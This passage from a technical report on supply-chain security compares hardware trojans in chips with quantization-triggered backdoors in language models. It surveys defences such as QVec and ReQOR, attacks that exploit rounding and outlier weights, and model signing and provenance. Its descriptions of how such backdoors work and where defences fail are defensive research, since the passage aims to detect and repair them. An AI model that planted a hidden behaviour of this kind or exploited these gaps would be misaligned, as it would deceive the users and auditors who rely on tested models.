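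The 84% is partly an extrapolation, since it relies on a rule of thumb about which violations an engineer can fix. The defenders also had no chance to respond, because their layouts dated from March 2023 and the attackers kept working until November. But a real attacker at a foundry has the same advantage, since the foundry receives the layout only when the designers have finished it. The contest did not test whether anyone would have found the trojans after manufacture, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary testing might have exposed some of them.

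The defences were still worth having because they made most attempts harder, in most cases without making the chip larger, slower or more power-hungry. But the defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080, and a single automated attempt to insert a trojan took only tens of minutes.

### Monitoring a chip in use

Because a tight layout can't rule out a trojan, engineers have also proposed circuits that monitor the chip while it runs. Some measure physical conditions. A ring oscillator, for example, is a loop of gates whose output switches at a speed that depends on the local supply voltage. Several oscillators spread across a chip can show that one area is drawing more current than it should.

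Other monitors check behaviour against rules, such as a rule that a program may gain full privileges only through certain instructions. If something breaks a rule, the monitor can stop the chip or hand control to software, much as Hicks and colleagues' system did. A customer can also run the same computation on chips from different manufacturers and compare the results.

A monitor can detect a trojan without anyone guessing the trigger, because it is running when the trigger occurs. However, it detects only the kinds of harm its designers thought of, and the alarm may come after a key has leaked. The foundry that might have added the trojan usually makes the monitor too.

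### The room that rounding leaves

A quantizer rounds away small differences between weights, which leaves room for a trojan even though a model file has no empty area. In the earlier example, a quantizer that rounds to multiples of 0.25 turns both 0.31 and 0.37 into 0.25. An attacker can use this freedom to make the source model behave well while controlling what its weights become after rounding. Several published defences try to break that control by making some weights round differently.

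The simplest defense adds a little random noise to every weight before quantization. A weight of 0.37 rounds down to 0.25, but it is just below the point where it would round up to 0.5. Its rounding error is 0.12, close to the maximum of 0.125. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would push it past that point about 31% of the time, but would almost never change how 0.31 rounds. The noise therefore mostly changes how weights with large rounding errors are rounded.

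The weights with the largest rounding errors seem to matter most to the backdoor. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) reversed the rounding direction of some weights in a backdoored image classifier. Reversing the 10% with the largest errors cut the attack success rate to nearly zero, while reversing those with the smallest errors helped less. At 4 bits, though, accuracy became erratic and sometimes fell sharply. The researchers think some parts of the network serve both the backdoor and the normal task.

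The full method, EFRAP, tries to avoid this damage by choosing how to round each weight. The goals are to reverse the rounding where the error is large and to keep each layer's output close to the original by making (Wx − Q(W)x)² small, where x is the layer's input, W is its original weights and Q(W) is the rounded weights. EFRAP needs about 1% of the clean data, without labels.

QuantGuard, introduced in *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to language models. It adjusts the model before quantization, so users can keep their usual quantizer. Its optimization favours reversing the rounding of high-error weights, but also favours preserving the model's output probabilities and keeping its weights near their original values. In tests on six language models, QuantGuard reduced the planted behaviours to about the level of clean models. FlipGuard,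 from the same team, changes high-error weights without this optimization.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, subtract the shift that quantization causes. Their method, QVec, quantizes the model once, calculates the shift δ = Q(W) − W, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

W′ = W − αδ

The user then quantizes W′ instead of W. The number α sets the strength of the correction. Yang and colleagues interpret δ as a direction that carries the malicious behaviour, because moving the weights gradually from W towards Q(W) makes the behaviour appear gradually.

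In the toy example, the weight 0.37 has a δ of −0.12, so an α of 0.3 moves it to 0.406, which rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.25. The same α moves 0.31 to 0.328, which still rounds to 0.25. QVec therefore also reverses the rounding of high-error weights. On an evenly spaced grid with an α of 0.3, these are the weights whose error is more than 1/1.3, or 77%, of the maximum. If the errors are spread evenly, that is about 23% of all weights, enough to affect much more than a backdoor.

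Yang and colleagues compared several defences on image classifiers. On one network that sorts small pictures into 200 classes, two attacks at two levels of precision succeeded 97 to 100% of the time without a defence. The success rates were 5 to 99% with noise, 0.3 to 7% with EFRAP, and 0.04 to 10% with QVec. EFRAP did much worse on a smaller network at 4 bits, where one attack still succeeded 39% of the time and accuracy fell from 33% to 20%.

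QVec accepts a correction only if the model keeps at least a set share of its accuracy, such as 95% or 98%. In one case, no correction met the 98% requirement, so QVec left the model unchanged and the backdoor intact.

QVec worked well against planted text in language models. A small Gemma model produced the attacker's keyword in 80 to 93% of answers after quantization, and QVec cut this to 0.07% in all three number formats tested. With QVec, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by about one point in two of the formats and seven in the third. QVec also raised a small programming model's share of secure code from 3–5% to 77–90%, while noise raised it to 48–67%.

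Most of these methods address only backdoors that rounding activates. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) presents a method for image classifiers that is meant to work against backdoors activated by pruning as well.

### How ReQOR repairs a quantized model

ReQOR, a repair method by Seo and colleagues, leaves the quantized weights unchanged and corrects each module's output. To do this, it first has to separate the error that the module adds from the error already in its input.

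Suppose a module multiplies its input by 0.31, and quantization changes that weight to 0.25. In the full-precision model the module receives an input of 1, but in the quantized model it receives 0.8, because earlier modules contain rounding errors too. The outputs are 0.31 and 0.20, a difference of 0.11. Given the same input of 0.8, the two versions of the module would output 0.248 and 0.20. So this module's own rounding error accounts for 0.048 of the difference, and errors from earlier modules account for the other 0.062.

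In general, with F for the full-precision module, Q for the quantized one, and x_F and x_Q for the inputs they receive:

F(x_F) − Q(x_Q) = [F(x_Q) − Q(x_Q)] + [F(x_F) − F(x_Q)]

The first bracket is the module's own error and the second is the inherited error. ReQOR measures only the first. It runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts, generating up to 16 tokens in reply to each. As the model runs, ReQOR records every module's own error as a list of numbers, one for each of the module's outputs. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds the directions along which these errors are largest, much as the 2007 chip fingerprint used directions to describe variation in power.

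In the comparison mentioned earlier, Seo and colleagues measured three pairs of attacked and clean models. The errors were 15 to 21% larger in the attacked models, and the table shows how much more concentrated they were.

| Model | Share of error along the main direction, clean | Share of error along the main direction, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 32% |
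| Llama-3.2-3B | 16% | 32% |

The main directions also differed between the clean and attacked versions. This difference is a clue to how the attacks work, but it would be hard to use for detection because users seldom have a clean version for comparison, and the clean models already differed considerably from one another.

The repair restores the full-precision calculation along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of the quantized calculation unchanged. For an input z, the repaired module calculates

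Q(z) + [F(z) − Q(z)]P

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. Because these modules are linear, ReQOR can work out the correction in advance and store it as a small adapter. The deployed model doesn't need the full-precision weights, and the method involves no training.

The result depends heavily on which directions are restored. In the three models above, the planted behaviours appeared in 76%, 89% and 18% of cases after quantization. Restoring the 32 main directions in each module reduced all three rates to zero. Restoring 32 random directions left them at 64%, 85% and 12%. Restoring a single well-chosen direction per module was also enough in these models, but restoring the main direction of the weights' rounding errors left an average rate of 30%.

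The result also depends on which model supplies the inputs. With one direction per module, the behaviour's rate was zero in all nine tests when the inputs were recorded while the quantized model generated its answers. With inputs from the full-precision model, the behaviour remained in five of the nine tests, at rates of up to 13%.

ReQOR is closely related to existing methods for recovering accuracy lost to quantization. Seo and colleagues prove that two of them give the same correction under ideal conditions. In a test on one model, one of these methods, QERA, also removed the behaviour completely once it used inputs from the quantized model. Making a quantized model more accurate can therefore also make it more secure, provided the correction covers the right errors.

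### Comparing the repairs

Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR and the earlier methods on four language models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights. They used three attacks and three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. For each of the 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, they averaged the results over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. The table gives the highest rate each defence left in any combination. It also gives the range, across the four models, of the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column gives the average rate under an outlier attack, which works differently from the other three.

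| Defence | Tuned by watching the attack? | Highest rate left | Change in MMLU score, in points | Average rate, outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0 | 68% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.001 | Yes | 11% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 59% |
| FlipGuard | Yes | 33% | −2.9 to −0.4 | Not tested |
| QVec | Yes | 6% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 66% |
| QuantGuard | No | 63% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | No | 12% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 7% |
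| ReQOR, all recorded directions | No | 11% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

On the first three attacks, plain noise suppressed the behaviour almost as well as ReQOR did. QuantGuard's 63% also makes it look worse than it is, since its next-highest rate was under 4%. The 63% came from an altered Gemma model that scored about 25% on MMLU even before quantization, which is no better than guessing on four-option questions. A buyer would probably have rejected that model anyway.

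ReQOR's clearest advantage on these attacks is in the model's general ability. The other methods make the quantized weights less faithful to the source model in some respects, whereas ReQOR restores some of the precision lost in quantization. It also raised the average MMLU score of clean quantized models from 59.3 to 60.7, so a user can apply it without first deciding whether a model is suspect.

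The second column matters because a defender usually doesn't know what an attacker has planted. It is hard to choose the right amount of noise, for instance, without watching the behaviour disappear. A standard deviation of 0.0001 left the behaviour at rates of up to 48%, and 0.01 reduced the models to guessing on MMLU. QVec has the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's aim, but the last step of their procedure picks the correction with the lowest attack success rate. Seo and colleagues instead used one fixed strength throughout, which suppressed the behaviours, but the models lost much of their general knowledge.

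QuantGuard and ReQOR avoid this problem because they use only harmless text. QuantGuard needs 1,000 samples and repeated optimization, while ReQOR needs 50 prompts and a single calculation.

### An attack that changes the grid

The first three attacks rely on where weights lie between the points of the rounding grid. The outlier attack, which Zhan, Egashira and colleagues published in May 2026, instead uses a few unusually large weights to stretch the grid so far that the ordinary weights around them round to zero.

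This explains why most of the earlier defences failed. If the spacing between grid points grew from 0.25 to 10, a weight of 0.37 would round to zero, and adding a little noise would not change that. QuantGuard chooses between neighbouring grid points, which doesn't help much when neither is close to the original weight. ReQOR's correction is separate from the quantized weights, so the grid does not limit it.

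In the chip contest, too, defenders closed the gaps they knew about, and the attackers made new ones by rearranging the circuit. A defence that removes one kind of room should therefore be tested against attacks that use another kind before anyone relies on it.

The version of ReQOR that uses only 32 directions per module also performed poorly on the largest model in this test, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model still complied with 22% and 29% of harmful requests in the two 4-bit formats, compared with at most 1.3% when ReQOR used all recorded directions.

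However, the full repair takes a lot of memory. On average, the four smaller models needed 9.74 GiB at 32 bits per weight and 2.81 GiB after quantization, which the full repair raised to 4.90 GiB. At 16 bits per weight, a common format for released models, the source models would need about 4.87 GiB, so a user with enough memory for the full repair could run the source model instead of quantizing it. The 32-direction version needs only 2.90 GiB. Recording fewer prompts also shrinks the full repair. On one model, using ten prompts instead of 50 cut the size of the correction by almost four-fifths, and the average rate stayed below 1%.

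### When the source model is not a good guide

All these repairs assume that the source model behaves well. EFRAP and QuantGuard try to preserve its outputs, QVec moves the weights away from their quantized values, and ReQOR restores part of its calculation. If the source model already misbehaves, a successful repair preserves the misbehaviour.

One of the altered Gemma models already complied with 67% of harmful requests before quantization, so Seo and colleagues excluded its 8-bit version from their averages. After the full ReQOR repair, that version still complied with 71%. An ordinary backdoor that is active in the source model would probably survive the repair too, and Yang and colleagues state that QVec does not address such backdoors. They also exclude quantization software supplied by an attacker.

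A user should therefore test the source model before repairing the quantized one, to see whether the source model's behaviour is worth restoring, and then test the repaired model too. Seo and colleagues used 150 prompts for each behaviour and format, so a behaviour that never appeared in their tests could still have a true rate of up to about 2%.

Backdoors that need both quantization and a secret phrase may be harder for ReQOR to repair. The behaviours in its tests needed no phrase, and it uses harmless prompts to learn which directions to restore. If a module's error becomes large only when the phrase appears, those prompts may not reveal the direction that needs restoring. Seo and colleagues raise a related concern that attackers could design a model whose errors hardly show on harmless text, but they did not test ReQOR against such attackers.

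## Trusted foundries, signed models and verified conversion

The repairs just described assume a well-behaved source model, and a side-by-side comparison needs a trusted reference. A buyer who can't fully verify a product can instead try to control who makes it. The US government has done this for military chips since 2004, and its experience shows how much such control can guarantee and how hard it is to maintain.

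### How a chip supplier becomes trusted

The US government once had a more direct solution, its own chip laboratory. The National Security Agency (NSA) launched the laboratory in 1990, and the company National Semiconductor ran it, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). But each new generation of chips needed a more expensive plant, and production was moving to Asia. In 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications.

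The Trusted Foundry Program began a year later. Mak (2015) described it to Congress in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The program was meant to reduce the risks of relying on foreign manufacturers and to give the government a supplier that would accept small orders. Its first supplier was IBM, the only US-based company that could meet the government's needs for trusted leading-edge chips.

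In 2006 the Defense Department began accrediting firms that offered older technology, and it later added firms that design, package or test chips. Accreditation lets firms bid for contracts but does not guarantee them business. The department's Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits the suppliers. It has also managed the foundry contracts since the NSA handed them over, which Blessing dates to 2016.

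To gain accreditation, a company needs security clearances for its buildings and staff. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a presentation to defence engineers, lists the other requirements. They include quality and process controls, a system for tracking design changes, internal and external audits, and a documented chain of custody to account for each chip at every step.

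DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. Accreditation therefore applies to an organisation and how it works, and doesn't require taking the chips apart. Accredited suppliers promise to prevent tampering, protect designs from prying and avoid foreseeable supply interruptions.

Defense Department rules require accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for military use, but most military chips are ordinary commercial products, which the rules do not cover. In 2023, at Congress's request, the Air Force's chief scientist led a panel of 27 experts that reviewed the department's approach. The panel found that the vast majority of the department's chip purchases bypassed the trusted supply chain (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable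 Assurance Effort*).

The panel also disagreed with DMEA about what accreditation achieves. It concluded that the program mainly keeps classified designs secret, and relies on good commercial practice to keep the chips free of tampering without checking that it does. The panel said it is reasonable to assume that cleared employees have not sabotaged a chip, but nobody can prove it. Clearances and custody records make tampering harder, but they provide no direct evidence about the finished chip.

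### Dependence on one foundry

By August 2014 the department had accredited 64 suppliers. Sixteen of them, including IBM, could manufacture chips, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technology the department needed, which GAO defined as features of 90 nanometres or smaller. Industry officials told GAO that this was why contractors had made little use of the other suppliers.

In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government. Coleman's panel noted that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business. The transfer went through in July 2015, leaving the military's only trusted source of advanced chips with a foreign owner.

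At a hearing that October, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), Defense Department official Andre Gudger said losing access to the plants would cost the department alone more than $1 billion. Mak told the same hearing that the department had no short-term alternative. Its strategy had covered tampering and secrecy but not the risk of relying on one company.

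The department could do little to change this as a customer. A leading-edge plant cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more to run. Chip makers recover that money by selling huge numbers of chips for products that are soon replaced. The military orders small numbers of unusual chips and may need the same ones for decades. Gudger said the military accounted for less than 1% of the market.

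The department transferred IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries, which kept the supply going for a while. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing chips below 12 nanometres, so the program could no longer offer the most advanced technology. Accrediting more suppliers did not solve this. According to a 2016 National Academies workshop, the program had 72 accredited suppliers, 22 of which could provide a full foundry service, but in 2023 Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nanometres.

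For example, one military satellite-navigation receiver needed a chip made with technology that no accredited supplier had, and the department refused to exempt the chip from the rule. The project team then had to write an analysis explaining how it would protect the chip in a commercial foundry. The department approved the plan, but getting access to the technology took more than two years.

GlobalFoundries remains the main trusted source for less advanced chips. In September 2023 it won a new ten-year contract, which DMEA values at $3.13 billion. For more advanced chips, the department awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 for the Secure Enclave programme. The National Academies concluded the same year that neither the department nor its contractors could afford to maintain their own leading-edge plants.

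### From trusted people to evidence

The department had already begun to look for a method that would work in a commercial factory. Under what it called quantifiable assurance, a foundry shares data from its normal quality checks, and the government checks that data for signs of tampering. For example, if a batch of chips spends an unexplained extra day at one step, someone may have had a chance to alter them.

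The transition started in July 2020 and soon fell behind schedule. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the department had missed a January 2021 legal deadline for setting security standards. The NSA had also declined to help lead the work because it could not increase its capability in the time required.

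The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) describes a way to decide how much protection a chip needs. It sets three levels of assurance according to how much harm a failure or takeover of the whole system would do. Engineers then estimate how hard each possible attack would be and how useful it would be to an adversary, considering the access, technology and money it requires, the damage it could do, and how precisely the attacker could target it.

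By these measures, uploading an altered model to a public hub is an easy attack. It requires one account and published techniques, although the attacker can't choose who downloads the model.

Less important parts of a system may receive a lower level, but only if an adversary who took them over could not use them to reach something more important. The NSA gives the example of a simple power distribution component that could do catastrophic harm if an adversary controlled it. Similarly, a language model adapter may be a tiny fraction of the main model's size, but it can change every answer, so it needs checks as strict as the main model's.

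Coleman's panel supported the new approach but objected to its name, since nobody can quantify assurance. It described the older program as trusting humans and the newer one as trusting data, and recommended using both. In a pilot, two design teams sent three chips to two foundries, and all of them supplied the data the government requested. The pilot revealed inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities. But companies were reluctant to share proprietary information, which could make the method hard to use widely.

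The panel thought an adversary was most likely to tamper with a chip during design, packaging, testing or configuration, and least likely to do so during the manufacture of masks and wafers. The department had concentrated on protecting manufacture, but the panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter an advanced chip at the foundry without anyone noticing.

This was expert opinion, not a test result, and the attack that Dorschel and colleagues studied is a reason to treat it with caution. If an employee swaps a few cells in the layout file before the foundry makes the masks, every later step can run normally, and data about delays or faulty wafers might contain no sign of the swap. Still, Polian and colleagues also thought foundry tampering less likely than an attack on a design company. The panel's broader advice, that a buyer should not spend the whole security budget on the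 step where an attack is easiest to imagine, applies to models too.

### US policy in 2026

Current policy combines the two approaches. *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), a Department of Defense instruction that took effect in June, directs military organisations to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. More generally, they may meet their needs through accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or another method that a senior official has approved. The instruction defines evidence-based assurance as justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence and data. Test results and the use of an accredited supplier both count as evidence.

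On 25 August 2026 the NSA released two reports on custom chips. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) describes one as a catalogue of 18 categories of attack, including those involving design software and bought-in circuit blocks. The other gives recommendations for the lowest level of assurance, and reports on the two higher levels are still to come. The NSA had already covered all three levels for FPGAs by 2024 (NSA, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*).

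Rambus, which sells chip technology and has a commercial interest in the subject, gives a more detailed account of the second report. Projects must still use accredited suppliers unless they obtain a waiver. The report recommends extra validation to address the risks of any step done outside the accredited process. It does not cover the software that runs on the chip.

The government is also trying to widen its choice of foundries. In July 2026 DMEA invited bids for contracts worth up to $500 million to speed up access to American plants (Jamison, 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*). Later that month Intel completed a defence-backed prototype programme based on 18A, one of its advanced processes (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*).

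### Splitting a chip between two foundries

Split manufacturing lets a chip designer use an advanced foundry without trusting it completely. That foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, which require its most advanced equipment. A second, trusted foundry adds the upper layers, which are coarser and cheaper to make. The first foundry never receives the full wiring plan, so an attacker there finds it harder to work out where to connect a trojan.

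Its known weakness is that layout software places connected cells close together, so an attacker can often guess the missing connections.

The idea is of little use against most of the model backdoors covered so far. It works by hiding a design from the manufacturer, but an attacker who publishes a malicious source model already knows every weight in it.

### What a model's signature proves

A digital signature is a model's nearest equivalent to a chip's chain of custody. To sign a model, the publisher's software first reduces the file to a short number called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

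The publisher then signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. If the check passes, the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it.

Checking a model's signature exposes changes made after signing by a download site, a hacked server or anyone else who handled the file. But it does not show that the model was harmless when the publisher signed it. An attacker can produce a valid signature for a backdoored model with their own key, or use a stolen key to sign files in the victim's name.

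A signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. The attackers who hid malware in models on Hugging Face altered the chat template as well, and a signature on the weights alone would not protect users from that kind of change. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software can sign all of a model's files together, so replacing any one of them makes the check fail.

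Most importantly for transformation-triggered backdoors, a signature on the source model does not carry over to the deployed one, because quantization produces a new file with a new hash. A company may verify a developer's signature, quantize the model and run a file that nobody has signed. If a volunteer quantizes the model and signs the result, that signature shows who released the new file, but not how they made it.

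### Records of a model's origin

A provenance record is meant to supply that evidence. It is a signed statement of which files went into a conversion, which program processed them, what settings it used and what file came out. The software-security framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades these records by how hard they are to forge. At the lowest level, a record only has to exist. At higher levels, a separate build service creates and signs it, and the person who requested the work cannot alter it.

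The record for a quantized model needs more detail than people usually give. A label such as "4-bit GPTQ" leaves out the calibration text, which can determine whether a backdoor activates. A full record should include hashes of the source model and calibration text, the exact version of the quantization program, and all its settings.

A related document, the bill of materials, lists a product's components. For a language model, these could include the base model, any adapters, the models that went into a merge and the datasets used for fine-tuning. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, added fields for machine-learning models in 2023 and 2024 respectively.

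A component list is most useful after somebody has found a problem. If a popular base model turns out to contain a backdoor, a company can search its lists for every deployed model derived from it. But a list records only what its maker declared, so it may leave out a component, and even an accurate list can include a malicious component.

### Repeating the conversion

A user can repeat the conversion instead of trusting a record of it. If two organisations run the same program with the same settings on the same source model and get identical files, neither of them secretly altered the result. A conversion that can be checked this way is called reproducible.

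Model users have a large advantage over chip buyers because they can check a conversion by repeating it, while a chip buyer cannot build a second foundry to check the first one's work. A single computer can often quantize a model with 8 billion weights in minutes or hours. Users of an open-weight model also have all the weights, whereas the navigation-receiver project could not rebuild its own design for an independent check because licensing terms kept some suppliers' circuit blocks out of the files it received.

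Getting identical files can still be difficult. Simple rounding always turns the same weight into the same value, but methods such as GPTQ adjust the weights during conversion, and different processors may calculate the adjustments slightly differently. On a grid with steps of 0.25, a weight that one processor calculates as 0.3749999 rounds to 0.25, while one that another processor calculates as 0.3750001 rounds to 0.5. The two files would then have different hashes even though nobody had tampered with either. Organisations that want to compare files should therefore agree on the processor and software versions as well as the settings.

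If the conversion program is malicious, two organisations that use the same release will get the same bad file. Repeating the conversion reveals a dishonest person or a hacked computer, but finding a problem in the program requires a second, independently written program or a careful inspection of the code. Writing a second program is realistic for simple number formats.

A company can also convert every model itself and refuse files quantized by strangers. It then doesn't have to trust online conversion services, or volunteers and anonymous accounts that have little to lose by tampering. In 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack a Hugging Face service that converted models to a safer file format, and use it to propose altered files in the service's name.

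In-house conversion does not protect against a hostile source model, because a correctly working converter still activates the backdoor. Reproducible conversion has the same limitation. Two honest organisations that convert the model will produce identical backdoored copies and may be reassured that they match.

| Measure | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the source model | The file matches what the key's holder signed | Backdoors planted before signing, and all later conversions |
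| Signature on the deployed model | The file matches what the converter signed | A dishonest converter or a hostile source model |
| Provenance record | What its signer says went into the file, and how | False entries and a hostile source model |
| Bill of materials | Which components the maker declared | Missing entries and malicious components |
| Reproduced conversion | This source, program and settings give this file | A malicious program or a hostile source model |
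| In-house conversion | No outsider carried out the conversion | A malicious program or a hostile source model |

### Extending trust back to training

Five of the six measures don't rule out a hostile source model, and neither does a signature on the source model if the attacker signs it. To rule one out by controlling who handles the model, a company would have to trust everyone who could have influenced its training, including anyone who chose the data, wrote the training code, fine-tuned the model or had permission to edit its weights.

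A customer can afford to repeat a model's conversion, but the economics of training are closer to those of chipmaking. Training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, and small differences in arithmetic can make a second run end with different weights. A customer therefore generally cannot check a developer's training by repeating it, and has to rely on the developer's records, staff controls and audits. DMEA examines similar things when it accredits a foundry.

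A developer can sign the hashes of its datasets and intermediate model versions as training proceeds, so that nobody can replace them later without detection. These records would help investigators establish when a backdoor appeared and who had access at the time. But a complete training history would not prove that every example in the data was harmless, just as accrediting a foundry never proved that its cleared employees had not tampered with a chip.

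The foundry program also shows the risk of relying on too few suppliers. A company that approves only one developer's models depends on that developer's prices, licence terms and continued existence, as the Defense Department depended on IBM's. If the company approves several developers and tests all their models, it can switch to another when one stops releasing weights.

### Approving the file that runs

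Official guidance has started to cover model integrity, though it is less specific about conversion. The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, calls for developers to publish hashes for the model components they share. Under the code, they should also treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. This could apply to quantization, but the code doesn't specify whether compressing a model counts as a major update.

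In May 2025 the NSA and partner agencies recommended digital signatures and provenance tracking for the data that AI systems use. Neither their guidance nor the British code specifically requires anyone to retest a model after quantizing or merging it.

European Union rules are unlikely to fill this gap for most users. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Quantization uses a tiny fraction of that, yet it can activate a backdoor. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to whether a modified model needs new safety tests.

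The NSA's approach to custom chips, as Rambus describes it, suggests a better rule, which is to do more validation when a step takes place outside the trusted process. For models, this would mean that a model transformed after its last test has to be tested again, whoever did the transformation.

The approval that follows should identify the deployed model by its hash, not by a name such as "Llama, 4-bit". It should also cover the adapters, chat template, software version and type of processor, since these can all affect the answers. The server can then check these against the approved list each time it starts and refuse to load anything that doesn't match. If the software quantizes weights while loading them, the approval also has to specify the loading settings, because the hash of the stored file doesn't cover them.
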